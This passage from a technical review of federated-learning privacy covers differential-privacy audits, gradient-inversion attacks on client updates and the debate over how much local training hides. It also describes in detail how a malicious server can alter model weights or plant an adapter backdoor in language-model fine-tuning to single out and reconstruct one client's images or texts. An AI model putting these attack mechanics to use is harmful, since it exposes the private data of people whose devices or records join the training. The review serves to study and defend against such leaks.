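| 16 | 5.25 | 13.95 | 13.80 |

Nasr and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees every update but can insert only a real input, which they consider a particularly good match for federated learning. On a large image network, the measured ε stayed close to the proven one for values below 10. On a smaller network, it was well below the proven one. An attacker who saw only the finished model did much worse, measuring an ε of about 1.6 against a proven 8 on the large network and less elsewhere.

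A weak attack caused part of that last gap. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) started training from weights chosen to make the target record stand out, which the proof for DP-SGD allows. With a proven ε of 10, they measured 6.95 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 4.96 on the full dataset, using only the final model. This condition is more realistic than it may seem, because the server chooses the starting weights in federated learning.

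Audits with powerful attackers are also good at finding bugs. In one of the 2023 tests, the code clipped the average of the gradients instead of each gradient. The reported ε was 1.27, but the audit showed that the true value was above 35.

Repeating the training takes a lot of time and compute when a single federated run can last weeks. *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that estimates the privacy loss during the same run that produces the model. The method needs no prior knowledge of the model's architecture, the task or the DP algorithm, and its estimates are provably correct for the Gaussian mechanism.

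### Noise on a single client's gradient

*Measuring Lower Bounds of Local Differential Privacy via Adversary Instantiations* (Matsumoto, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) reports the audit that comes closest to a worst-case test with noise. A client sends one randomised gradient, and the attacker must decide which of two known gradients it came from.

The client randomizes its gradient's direction instead of adding Gaussian noise. It clips the gradient to a length of at most L, then stretches it to length L, reversing its direction with a probability that is higher for shorter gradients. It then sends a random vector of length 1, which lies on the same side as the stretched gradient with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 98% for ε = 4. The vector carries no other information about the gradient's direction.

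The six adversaries differ in how the two gradients arise. The table gives the measured ε on handwritten digits when the proven limit is 4, averaged over ten runs of 10,000 trials.

| Adversary | How the two gradients arise | Attacker sees the noisy gradient | Attacker sees only the updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | From two ordinary images | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Input perturbation | From an image and an altered copy | 0.58 | 0.05 |
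| Parameter retrogression | From one image, with normal and worsened weights | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Gradient flip | A real gradient and its exact opposite | 3.99 | 0.71 |
| Collusion | As above, with a model the server has sabotaged | 4.07 | 1.56 |
| Dummy gradient | An artificial full-length vector and its opposite | 4.05 | 1.60 |

The last three adversaries reach the limit when they see the noisy gradient, and the values slightly above 4 are sampling error. In all three cases the client sends a manipulated gradient, which an honest client would not do. Matsumoto and colleagues therefore conclude that the worst case is unrealistic and that operators might relax ε, perhaps to 8, if they can rule out such manipulation.

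The measured ε for the benign case is low partly because the study's attacker must name one of the two gradients every time. If the two gradients are at right angles and both have at least length L, the study's rule is right 74% of the time, which gives a measured ε of about 1.05, close to the 0.94 in the table. A more cautious attacker would name the second gradient only when the vector lies on the second gradient's side and not on the first's. This happens 49% of the time if the second gradient is the true one and 0.9% of the time if it is not. The ratio is e⁴, so this attacker reaches the proven limit with two ordinary images and an honest client. Shorter gradients leak less, because the client reverses them more often. But relaxing ε because the benign score is low would be risky.

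### What an attacker can reconstruct through noise

An audit measures how well an attacker can distinguish two possibilities, whereas gradient inversion has to pick out one record among a vast number. Differential privacy limits this too. Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, describe how the limits developed. Balle and colleagues introduced a general definition in 2022. The one record that their informed adversary lacks comes from a known distribution π. A mechanism is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack can get within an error of η with a probability above γ:

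Pr[error(Z, R(output)) ≤ η] ≤ γ

Here Z is the unknown record and R is any attack. In 2023 Hayes and colleagues derived a limit for an attacker who has a list of candidates that includes the true record and only has to pick the right one. If blind guessing succeeds with probability κ, then for T looks at an update with Gaussian noise the limit is

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ)

With ten candidates and σ = 1, one look raises the chance of success from 10% to at most 38.9%.

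Ziller and colleagues object that an attacker who already has the record has no need to reconstruct it, and they want a more realistic estimate of risk alongside the worst case. Their own attacker is still powerful. It replaces the client's model with one whose error is simply a weighted sum of the pixels. The gradient of that error with respect to the weights is the image itself, so without noise the server receives a perfect copy. But this attacker knows nothing about what the image might show. With clipping and noise, the server receives a dimmed copy covered in random speckle. For an image with N pixels, the expected correlation between the copy and the original is at most

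1/√(1 + N·σ²)

The table compares the two limits for an image with 1,000 pixels.

| Noise σ | Looks | Candidates on the list | Chance of picking the right one | Correlation without prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 38.9% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 97.0% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10.2% | 0.00 |

In the third row, the attacker with a list is almost certain to succeed, while the copy of the image is still nearly all noise. An operator would choose very different amounts of noise depending on which of these two figures they relied on.

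The second kind of limit is weaker than it appears because it describes only the raw output of one attack. For σ = 1, a clipping limit of 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the paper's highest expected PSNR is 0, but a plain grey image scores at least 6 without using the gradient. An attacker who knows what photographs generally look like can also remove much of the noise in that output, as the diffusion-based attack by Meng and colleagues does. Most real attackers fall between these two extremes, since they know the kind of data but don't have a list that contains the answer, and neither limit gives a close estimate for them.

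### How much noise DP-SGD needs

In January 2026, Ertan and van Dijk put a minimum on the noise that DP-SGD needs against the strongest attacker (*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*). They consider one pass over a shuffled dataset divided into M batches, with each record in exactly one batch. The noise in each batch's sum has standard deviation σ·C, where C is the clipping limit.

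The worst-case adversary sees all M noisy results and knows the sum of the other records' gradients in each batch. Subtracting each batch's known sum from its noisy result leaves M numbers. If the target record is absent, they are all pure noise. If it is present and its gradient has the full length C, one of them is higher by 1/σ standard deviations of the noise.

A simple attack is to look at the largest number. Among M draws of pure noise, the largest is typically no more than about √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is greater than that, the record's number tends to stand out. The theorem makes this precise. Either

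σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or the attacker's advantage is at least

½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

apart from a correction that is negligible for large M. The paper states the second part in terms of a distance κ, and the advantage is √2 times κ.

For M = 10,000, ln M is 9.21, so the minimum σ is 1/√18.4, or about 0.23. If σ is smaller, the adversary has an advantage of at least 0.45. The minimum falls slowly as M grows. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs and 0.17 for one of 5.8 billion images.

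Once the noise reaches the minimum, this argument no longer proves a large leak, but that does not make training private. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and σ at the minimum of 0.29, Ertan and van Dijk calculated that ε was at least 19.5 after one pass over the data and at least 219 after 25.

In their experiments, even this inadequate amount of noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy after 25 passes from 82% to 43% with batches of 128, and from 80% to 62% with batches of 512. But they chose most of the training settings for noiseless training and kept them when they added noise, which puts DP-SGD at a disadvantage. The CIFAR-10 model that Nasr and colleagues audited in 2023 reached 79% accuracy at a proven ε of 8. So the theorem's minimum holds, but the loss of accuracy depends heavily on batch size and tuning.

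Ertan and van Dijk also define a practical adversary, who sees the same noisy results but does not know the other records' gradients. This is closer to a server or an eavesdropper in federated learning. The theorem doesn't establish how well this adversary can do. The unknown gradients act as additional noise, and how much protection they add depends on the data. In a worst-case test with a single example, there are no other gradients to subtract, so the two adversaries have the same information. A client that trains on one record therefore needs protection against the stronger adversary.

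### Can other clients' updates replace the noise?

In a securely aggregated sum, the other clients' updates act as noise on each client's own update. If this noise were enough, a system could protect privacy without adding more noise and losing accuracy.

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, calculated how much information about one client's update the sum contains on average. For N clients that each use a batch of B examples in one FedSGD round, their limit is

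C₀·d/((N − 1)·B) + (d/2)·ln(N/(N − 1))

where d is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary and C₀ is a constant. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to the number of clients, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With 6,500 clients and a million directions, the second term comes to about 111 bits per round. That is tiny compared with what is on a phone, but it is enough to encode a 13-character password.

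In experiments with a small image network and 20 clients, the estimated leak was below 5% of the information in a client's batch. Because this figure is an average, a 5% leak from a batch of 20 images could mean a faint trace of each image or a complete copy of one.

The proof also assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution and that the gradients have a convenient statistical form. Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that the usual justification for this form does not cover networks with ReLUs. Clients that collude with the server weaken the protection because the server can subtract their updates from the sum.

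In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, three of the same researchers (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) later asked whether the sum could satisfy differential privacy. They start from a counterexample with four clients. In the last quarter of the coordinates, only the fourth client's update is nonzero, so the sum contains that part of the update exactly. If the client changes one record, these coordinates change, and the server can tell the difference with certainty. No finite ε therefore covers this case, as with a single noiseless update.

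A language model with a separate input table can produce the counterexample naturally. If only one phone out of 6,500 has typed the name of a rare drug, the row for that name in the summed update comes entirely from that phone. The server does not learn which phone it was, which is a real benefit. But the words around the name may identify the person, and differential privacy has to hold even if they do.

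Zhang and colleagues identify two conditions that would rule out such cases. The other clients' contributions must be random and independent of the target's update, and they must vary in every direction in which that update could move. If those contributions are also Gaussian, the sum satisfies differential privacy, but the guarantee's strength depends on the direction in which they vary least. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Two candidate updates that differ by 1 in the second direction are then as easy to distinguish as if σ were 0.1, and the advantage is above 0.999. Large networks have so many weights that the data cannot produce variation in every direction, so the researchers consider the conditions very unlikely to hold in practice and conclude that clients still need to add noise.

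Secure aggregation greatly reduces the noise that each client has to add. Suppose 6,500 clients want noise with a standard deviation of 35 in their sum. If each adds independent noise of 0.43, the total comes to about 35, because the variances of independent noise add. Without secure aggregation, each client would have to add the full 35 to protect itself from the server, and the noise in the sum would be about 2,800. But secure aggregation with small noise fails if the server isolates one client's update, because noise of 0.43 on an update of length 5 leaves the best attacker nearly certain.

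### Noise in deployed systems

The British English keyboard model that Xu and colleagues described uses a σ of 7, about thirty times the minimum of 0.23 for DP-SGD with 10,000 batches. The two systems differ in what they protect, however, since the keyboard's guarantee covers everything a user contributes. With a σ of 7, the best attacker's advantage in detecting a phone's contribution to one noisy sum is about 0.06.

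The 0.06 figure applies to outsiders but not to the server, which adds the noise itself. In the newer design by Daly and colleagues, the noise also limits what the operator can learn, as long as the secure hardware is sound.

An operator's published ε can also be too low. Ertan and van Dijk point out that most DP-SGD programs shuffle the data but calculate ε as if they drew each batch independently at random, which gives a lower value than shuffling can guarantee.

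Google can add so much noise because it averages updates from thousands of phones. The British English model's noise of 35 in the sum becomes about 0.005 per entry in an average over 6,500 phones. In an average over ten hospitals it would be 3.5, which would probably make the model useless. A hospital can instead protect individual patients and spread the noise over thousands of records, but this gives no guarantee about what the update reveals about the hospital as a whole.

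## How much of the leak survives more steps, larger batches and trained models?

Without noise or secure aggregation, a client's only protection against the server comes from ordinary training, in which clients usually take several steps on batches of data, often starting from a partly trained model. Two papers at the same security conference in August 2025 reached opposite conclusions about how much of the clients' data this hides. Du and colleagues called gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", while Fan and colleagues reported that they could still reconstruct clients' images under realistic conditions. Both groups assumed an honest-but-curious server, so the disagreement doesn't come from different assumptions about what the server may do.

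### What the early attacks took for granted

Doubts began with the code for the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues, which gave the attacker the mean and variance that BatchNorm layers had computed from the client's private batch. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. Clients don't need to send these statistics, so Huang and colleagues made the attacker estimate them from its own guess at the images, with their long-run averages as a rough guide.

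Without the exact statistics, the attack on a single large photograph no longer produced anything recognisable. The attack weakened less on batches of 32 small photographs. The average LPIPS rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, but the best-recovered image's score rose from 0.18 to 0.29, so the change gave the most protection to the images that had leaked most.

Huang and colleagues also objected to the assumption that the attacker knows the labels. A batch of 16 examples from a dataset with ten classes must include some classes more than once, and the inference methods of the time could not determine how often each class occurred. Wang, Hugh and Li argued in *More Than Enough Is Too Much* (2024) that this problem would be worse in practice, because one client's data often fall into only a few classes.

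The experiments by Fan and colleagues do not support that. Labels helped their attack, but it did not depend on them. On images of lung and colon tissue in batches of 32, the attack averaged a PSNR of 18.8 decibels when all of a client's images belonged to one class and 17.7 when they covered five. On ordinary photographs, leaving out label inference lowered the PSNR by 1.1 decibels in batches of 32 and by 2.0 in batches of 128.

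Wang and colleagues found that the code of several attacks, including the 2019 original, gave the attacker another advantage by drawing every weight at random from between −0.5 and 0.5 before computing the gradient. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, draws the weights of a layer with n inputs from between −1/√n and 1/√n, which is ±0.05 for 400 inputs. The 2019 attack could recover small photographs with the wider range, though only from well-chosen starting points. Its results were very noisy with PyTorch's range and hardly recognisable with a pre-trained model.

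On deeper networks, they traced much of the attacks' success to code that put the client's model into evaluation mode, whereas clients normally use training mode. Evaluation mode, also called inference mode, made some models leak in Valadi and colleagues' tests too.

Their most basic objection was that many attack papers treat a client's update as a gradient, which is inaccurate after several local steps. Dividing the update by the learning rate also fails to recover the gradient if the client uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, or weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

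A server can avoid the division by simulating the client's training. It trains its own copy of the model on guessed images and adjusts the images until the copy's weights change as the client's did. Wang and colleagues consider this the most feasible attack, but the server must know the number of images, the batch size, the learning rate and other training settings.

In one set of experiments, just two local steps on one image each visibly degraded the reconstructions, and the better of two attacks recovered only one image from a batch of 16. Both attacks used the L-BFGS search algorithm. Replacing L-BFGS was the change that helped most in Geiping and colleagues' tests, so a different algorithm might have recovered more.

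### Repeated steps on the same images

Geiping and colleagues had already simulated the client's training in 2020, and with much better results. They recovered a single image as well after 100 local steps as after one. For several images, they averaged 100 experiments on small photographs with an untrained network:

| How the client trained on eight images | Local steps | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of eight, one epoch | 1 | 16.5 |
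| One batch of eight, five epochs | 5 | 16.6 |
| Batches of two, one epoch | 4 | 14.7 |

Repeating the same batch did not lower the attacker's score, but splitting the images into smaller batches lowered it by nearly two decibels. The 2026 experiments by Badiya and colleagues on LoRA-trained models are consistent with the first finding, since their scores did not fall when the number of local steps rose from two to eight.

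The 100-step result is less impressive than it sounds, because the learning rate was only 0.0001. The one-weight model from earlier shows why the learning rate matters. It predicts w·x, starts at w = 1 and has a correct answer of 0, so its gradient is w·x². If the client has x = 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first gradient is 9, which lowers w to 0.91, and the second is 8.19. Dividing the total weight change by the learning rate gives 17.19.

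An attacker who mistakes 17.19 for a single gradient estimates x as its square root, 4.15. An attacker who knows there were two steps can halve 17.19 first and get 2.93. Simulating both steps recovers 3 exactly, though it also gives a second solution near 13.8, which a sensible limit on x would exclude. With a learning rate of 0.0001, dividing by the number of steps is not as far off as 2.93 until the client has taken 100 steps. The effect of extra steps therefore depends on the learning rate. When Geiping and colleagues raised the rate to 0.1, reconstruction failed after five steps, though they note that training would also diverge at that rate.

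Du and colleagues found a much steeper decline. Their clients repeatedly trained a ResNet-18 with PyTorch's usual starting weights on the same small batch. The table gives LPIPS scores for an attack that searches for the images directly.

| Local updates | Four images (CIFAR-10) | Eight images (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

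An attack that searches the outputs of an image generator declined too, from 0.075 to 0.198 on the four images.

To explain the decline, Du and colleagues prove a theorem about fully connected networks. Like the attacker who estimated x as 4.15, the theorem's attacker divides the whole update by the learning rate and treats the result as one gradient, so every gradient after the first counts as error. Even if all the gradients were identical, this error would grow with each step, but the attacker could remove it by dividing by the number of steps. An attack that compares only the directions of gradients, as Geiping and colleagues' does, avoids this part of the error. The theorem assumes a weak attacker, so it does not show that the update has lost information about the images.

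But another of their experiments shows that the attacker's mistake cannot be the whole explanation. In this one, each step used four new images. After ten steps, the direct search scored 0.143 when the attacker knew the client's training settings and 0.145 when it assumed a single step on all the images, so knowing the settings barely helped.

The contrast with the 2020 result is hard to explain because Du and colleagues do not give the client's learning rate when they describe these experiments. Their two experiments are also hard to reconcile, because eight steps on 32 different images gave a score of 0.131, which is better for the attacker than the 0.252 from eight steps on the same four images.

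### More images than the gradient can identify?

Each extra image in a batch adds unknowns, but the number of gradient entries stays the same. Du and colleagues prove that if the gradient has fewer entries than the batch has data values, some other batch produces the same gradient, at least to a first approximation. An attacker could then match the gradient and still have the wrong images.

The condition is stricter than it looks. The paper's example of realistic data is 64 images of 128×128 pixels, which in colour hold 64·128·128·3 values, or about 3.1 million. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the theorem does not apply. Nor does it apply to the paper's own batch-size and resolution tests on that network, where the largest input, a single image of 512×512 pixels, has fewer than 0.8 million values. The paper suggests that the practical limit is far below the theoretical one, which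 is plausible, but it does not prove this. The proof also considers only batches very close to the true one, and a slightly altered copy of a photograph can be as revealing as the original.

Fan and colleagues use the same kind of count to argue the opposite. They reason that the gradient probably fits only one batch, because a network usually has far more weights than a batch has pixels. Their example is a ResNet-10 with 4.9 million weights and a batch of 128 handwritten digits, which hold about 100,000 values. However, a batch of 64 of their medical images, at 224×224 pixels in colour, holds 9.6 million values, about twice the number of weights, and their attack still averaged a PSNR of 16.1 on such batches. Counting does not settle the question for either side, because real images are far from arbitrary lists of pixels and an attacker who favours smooth images can reject many false solutions.

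Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, offer another theoretical reason to expect worse results from larger batches. They prove an upper limit on the distance between the true batch and the recovered one, with a term that grows in proportion to

√(B·D)

where B is the batch size and D the number of values in each image. This is weaker support than it seems. The distance covers the whole batch, so if every pixel were off by the same amount, it would grow as √(B·D) even though no single image got any worse. The proof also assumes that the mismatch the attacker minimises has a simple bowl shape with one lowest point, which removes the difficulty of the search. Their experiments led them to conclude that ordinary FedAvg, with several local steps, itself resists attacks that match gradients without a generator or a malicious server.

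Experiments show that larger batches hinder the older attacks. Huang and colleagues gave the attacker the labels and BatchNorm statistics, and measured an average LPIPS of 0.19 for single images and 0.45 for batches of 16. Doubling the batch to 32 made no further difference.

Du and colleagues also counted exposed images, defined as those with a PSNR above 18 and an LPIPS below 0.1. On small photographs, direct search exposed 67% of the images in batches of five, 4% in batches of 20 and none in batches of 50. An attack using an image generator exposed only 0.1% of the images in batches of 100, but the most vulnerable image had an 8.75% chance of exposure. This casts doubt on their argument that an average score is good enough for this kind of attack because the images in a batch tend to be reconstructed about equally well.

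### A better search

Fan and colleagues mainly argue that earlier attacks failed because their searches never reached the solution. They ran iDLG on a small fully connected network, where a single example's gradient normally has only one solution. The search ended at noisy images with a PSNR of 10 to 11, whose gradients differed from the client's by 0.15 to 0.2.

To see whether that was close, they randomly shifted every pixel value in the true images up or down by 16 on a scale of 255. The gradients of these noisy copies were less than 0.1 away. The attack's images were therefore poor matches, even though their distances looked small. Restarting the search or temporarily enlarging its steps barely helped.

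They then worked out when a search gets closer to the true image x. Let x′ be the current guess and v the gradient of the mismatch with respect to x′, so that the search moves against v. Suppose that

⟨x′ − x, v⟩ > μ·‖x − x′‖²  and  ‖v‖² < L·‖x − x′‖²

A large μ means that moving against v leads towards the true image, and a small L means that v is not too long. Expanding the squared distance after a step of size s gives

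‖x − x′ₙₑᵥᵥ‖² < (1 + s²L − 2sμ)·‖x − x′‖²

The bracket is below 1 when the step size s is less than 2μ/L. For iDLG, this limit was tiny and kept changing, which made it hard to choose a step size that worked.

The paper's own attack, FedLeak, is designed to raise the limit. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, which is meant to increase μ. It also blends the direction at the current guess with the direction at a nearby point, which reduces overshooting. On small photographs in batches of 16, with a pre-trained network and one local step, FedLeak reached a PSNR of 23.1, while three older attacks scored between 9.9 and 11.3.

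The effect of dropping half the gradient is striking. In batches of 32, FedLeak scored 21.3 with half the entries and 15.1 with all of them. (The paper prints five of the scores from this comparison again in a table about a different setting, probably by mistake, but the 21.3 agrees with its main results.)

Du and colleagues found something similar. When they attacked the image network GoogLeNet using only the gradient of a single block, which holds 2.3% of the weights, they got an LPIPS of 0.088, compared with 0.205 using the full gradient. Part of a gradient cannot contain more information than the whole, so in both papers the attack on the full gradient left information unused. This is good evidence for Fan and colleagues' diagnosis, and some of it comes from researchers on the other side of the dispute.

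### Twelve steps on medical images

Fan and colleagues tested FedLeak with the two most common settings in their survey of practice, one local step and one local epoch. They used 25,000 microscope images of lung and colon tissue, set aside 5,000 for testing, and divided the rest among 100 clients. Each client had 200 images and used batches of 16, so one epoch took about 12 steps.

FedLeak's PSNR fell from 18.4 after one step to 13.6 after twelve. The older attacks hardly declined, only because they had already failed after one step. Geiping and colleagues' method, for example, scored 8.8 after one step and 8.6 after twelve.

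Each step in this test uses a new batch of 16 images, so adding steps also adds images, up to 192 for twelve steps. Fan and colleagues also tested larger single batches on the same data and network, so the effect of more steps can be separated from the effect of more images for up to 64 images.

| Images behind the update | PSNR, one step on a single batch | PSNR, successive steps on batches of 16 |
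|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.4 | 18.4 (one step) |
| 32 | 17.7 | 16.7 (two steps) |
| 64 | 16.1 | 15.6 (four steps) |
| 192 | Not tested | 13.6 (twelve steps) |

With 64 images, the PSNR falls by 2.3 decibels even when the client takes one step. Splitting the images over four steps lowers it by another 0.5 decibels, so most of the decline comes from having more images in the update, as Fan and colleagues also suggest. The learning rate was again 0.0001, so the weights moved little between steps. A client with a higher rate might gain more protection from taking several steps. The attack stopped working when the server received only the sum of three such clients' updates, which covers 576 images.

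A PSNR of 13.6 is low, and Fan and colleagues expect only a small portion of images to be recognisable at that level. Their three volunteers found that 20.4% of the recovered images strongly matched the originals, compared with 0.35% for the earlier attack by Yue and colleagues.

There are two reasons to treat the 20.4% with caution. First, the PSNR calculation paired each original with the recovered image most like it, and the volunteers' comparison may have done the same. Among 192 pictures of similar tissue, a fairly good match can arise by chance. The low rate for the earlier attack does not rule this out, because its images were poor overall. A stronger check would compare the recovered images with slides from other clients. Second, seeing that two tissue samples look alike does not identify a patient or a diagnosis.

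The paper also does not say whether the clients' BatchNorm layers were in training or evaluation mode, which Wang and colleagues found decisive for earlier attacks. Not all of the paper's results depend on the mode, however. With one step on batches of 32, FedLeak scored 17.7 on the main network and 15.6 on a vision transformer, a type of network that normally has no BatchNorm layers.

The additional steps lowered the model's accuracy from about 90% with one local step to 85% with twelve, which Fan and colleagues attribute to overfitting on each client's data. They still consider extra steps an effective way to reduce the leak. A hospital with no better protection might accept the five-point loss, but the defence comes with no guarantee.

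### Models that have already learned

As a model improves, its errors and gradients shrink. This should have less effect on the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues, which doesn't use a gradient's length. The table compares this attack's average PSNR on 100 small photographs with the 2019 attack's.

| Network | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
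| Small smooth network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

Training the small network ruined the 2019 attack but had no effect on the 2020 attack. This weakens the conclusion that Wang and colleagues drew from pre-trained models, since they used the 2019 attack for that comparison. Training the ResNet lowered the PSNR of the images recovered by both attacks, but Geiping and colleagues thought the images from the trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained one. In larger photographs recovered from trained networks, objects moved or appeared twice, and some animals took on features typical of their class in the training data.

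Du and colleagues reached the stronger conclusion that the attacks work only early in training. They trained nine image networks for 100 rounds and ran the 2020 attack in every round. For one of them, VGG-11, the PSNR started high but stayed below 10 after about 15 rounds. However, each round included ten local epochs, so if every client took part each time, the model had already passed over the data about 150 times by then. In a system where clients make one pass per round and join only occasionally, the vulnerable period could last for many more rounds.

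The difference between randomly initialised and pre-trained networks is smaller with the newer attack. Fan and colleagues measured a PSNR of 19.6 on randomly initialised networks and 17.7 on pre-trained ones, using tissue images in batches of 32. In batches of 64, the scores were 18.3 and 16.1. They ran attacks as late as round 10,000 and reported negligible differences after the first few rounds.

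The two groups also give almost opposite explanations for why models are more vulnerable early in training. Du and colleagues measure how much the gradient changes when they alter the image slightly, and find that attacks work best when it changes little, because this makes the search smoother. Fan and colleagues say that new models are easier to attack because they respond more strongly to the data. Both could be partly right, since the gradient has to change with the image to reveal anything about it, but abrupt changes make the search hard.

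Sources also disagree about how often clients start from a trained model. Wang and colleagues say that this is more common in production than training from scratch. Of the 89 medical papers that Fan and colleagues cite, 45 started from random weights and only 7 from pre-trained ones. These figures cover published studies in one field, so they do not refute a claim about production systems, but Wang and colleagues give no count of their own.

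### Where a recognisable image begins

In both 2025 papers, attacks become less effective with more images, more local steps and more training, and both papers recommend extra local steps as a protection. They disagree about whether the remaining leak is a threat, and much of that disagreement depends on how much leakage each counts as a threat.

Du and colleagues treat an image with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable. By that standard, every average in Huang and colleagues' tests counts as a failed recovery, including the 0.19 for single images with no defence. Yet Huang and colleagues described recovered images with an average of 0.45 as visually similar to the originals. The twelve-step images that volunteers matched 20.4% of the time had an average of 0.34. LPIPS scores can vary with image size and with the network that computes them, so a threshold from one paper may not suit another.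 Du and colleagues do not apply their own threshold strictly, since they describe data as still recoverable after two updates, when one score was 0.123.

A reconstructed image can also be recognisable without revealing anything private. Du and colleagues attacked photographs of clocks and recovered the outlines but not the time. In other photographs, they recovered the background but not the numbers or text. Losing the text would substantially protect a scanned letter, but the general appearance of a face or a rare skin condition may itself be private. A score that averages over all the pixels cannot distinguish these cases.

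### How many steps are realistic?

The two groups also consider clients with different amounts of data. In Wang and colleagues' training experiments on small photographs, a client makes five passes over 500 images in batches of 32, which takes about 78 steps. Du and colleagues assume that clients typically hold thousands or tens of thousands of examples. With 10,000 examples and the same batch size, a single pass takes more than 300 steps. Neither group attacked a client that took more than ten steps, so their view that these larger clients are safe is an extrapolation.

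Fan and colleagues' hardest test takes twelve steps because the client has only 200 images. One local epoch, which may be a common setting, can mean one step or several hundred, depending on how much data the client has. Their evidence therefore covers small clients much better than large ones.

Some clients can be small even when most are large. Du and colleagues tested defences in what they call a practical system, where 99 clients had 500 images each. They gave the victim only ten images to make the attack as effective as possible. With batches of ten and one epoch, the victim took a single local step.

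## What does the "worst case" leave out?

Du and colleagues think that worst-case tests exaggerate the danger to real clients, while other researchers object that the tests are too mild. A worst-case test examines one update, computed on an ordinary model and sent to a server that follows the protocol. A real attacker might choose the model, observe updates over many rounds, know a lot about the client's kind of data, or ignore the updates and query the finished model. The person at risk may also have contributed hundreds of similar records.

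### A server that chooses the weights

If the party that wants the data runs the server, it can change what it sends to clients. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) argues that the honest-but-curious assumption then looks contrived. It gives the example of services that let outside organisations train models on other people's devices. Such an organisation can't make a phone send its raw data, but it chooses the model.

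The model's weights determine how much each example contributes to a batch's gradient. *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this by changing only the last layer of an image classifier. That layer has one row of weights and one bias per class. The server picks a target class, then sets every other class's weights to zero and its bias to a large value. The model then assigns the target class a probability near zero for every image.

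The error reaches the earlier layers only through the rows of this last layer, and only the target class's row is nonzero. The δ for that row is the probability of the target class, minus one if the image belongs to it. Suppose the target class has a score of 0 and two other classes have scores of 10. The target's probability is then about 0.00002, so δ is nearly −1 for an image from the target class and 0.00002 for any other image. The signal from the first image to the earlier layers is about 44,000 times stronger, so their gradient comes almost entirely from that image. The server can then invert it like the gradient of a single example.

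If several images belong to the target class, the server singles one out by a feature, one of the numbers that the earlier layers compute. It sets the last layer so that the model confidently recognises target images whose feature is above a cutoff and rejects those below it. Recognised images have δs near zero, so an image that is alone below the cutoff dominates the gradient. With M target images, each with a 1/M chance of falling below the cutoff, the probability that exactly one does is

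M · (1/M) · (1 − 1/M)^(M−1) = (1 − 1/M)^(M−1)

This is 50% for two images and 39% for ten, and it never drops below 1/e (about 37%). The server can set the cutoff using other users' updates, because dividing the last layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the average features of the target class.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) tried a version of this attack on 100 batches of 128 small photographs and recovered an image from 77 of the batches. Du and colleagues recovered no images from batches of 50 when they used direct search with an honest model, although their standard for success was different.

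Fowl and colleagues instead add a layer at the front of the network. Its neurons all measure the same quantity, such as an image's brightness, but with different cutoffs. The server then isolates the images between two cutoffs by subtraction, as in the slicing attack by Diana and colleagues. If the cutoffs create k equally likely bins, the chance that an image in a batch of n is alone in its bin is (1 − 1/k)^(n−1). For 64 images and 1,000 bins, that is 94%.

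Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues describe an attack in *All You Need Is Matplotlib* that doesn't require knowing how the data are distributed. They shrink the positive weights in a fully connected layer so that most neurons stay off for most images, which makes it more likely that a neuron responds to only one image. With 1,000 neurons and a batch of 100 photographs, they extracted about 21 images exactly from an honest model and 45 from the altered one.

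### Reading one client's texts out of a sum

In *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack a system with secure aggregation. Ten clients fine-tune a language model, each on 800 texts, in 16 local steps of 50 texts. To save computation, the clients train only small modules added to the model, called adapters. The server modifies one adapter, next to the embedding layer, so that it records their training data.

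This adapter contains 2,000 neurons that all compute the same score for a text, but each neuron responds only to scores in its own narrow band, so a text switches on a single neuron. If no other text's score falls in that band, the neuron changes in only one of the 16 steps, and dividing its weight change by its bias change gives the text's embeddings. The adapter adds the same number to every entry of an embedding, and the next layer subtracts the average, so the adapter doesn't affect the model's output.

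To isolate the victim, the server sends the other nine clients a version of the model whose bands lie at the very edge of the range of scores. Hardly any of those clients' texts activate a neuron, so the clients add almost nothing to this part of the sum.

Across four models and four datasets, the attack recovered between 53% and 80% of the victim's texts, though the paper's summary gives 59% to 79%. If scores fell evenly and independently into 2,000 bands, 67% of 800 texts would be alone in their band, so the result is about what we would expect from the design.

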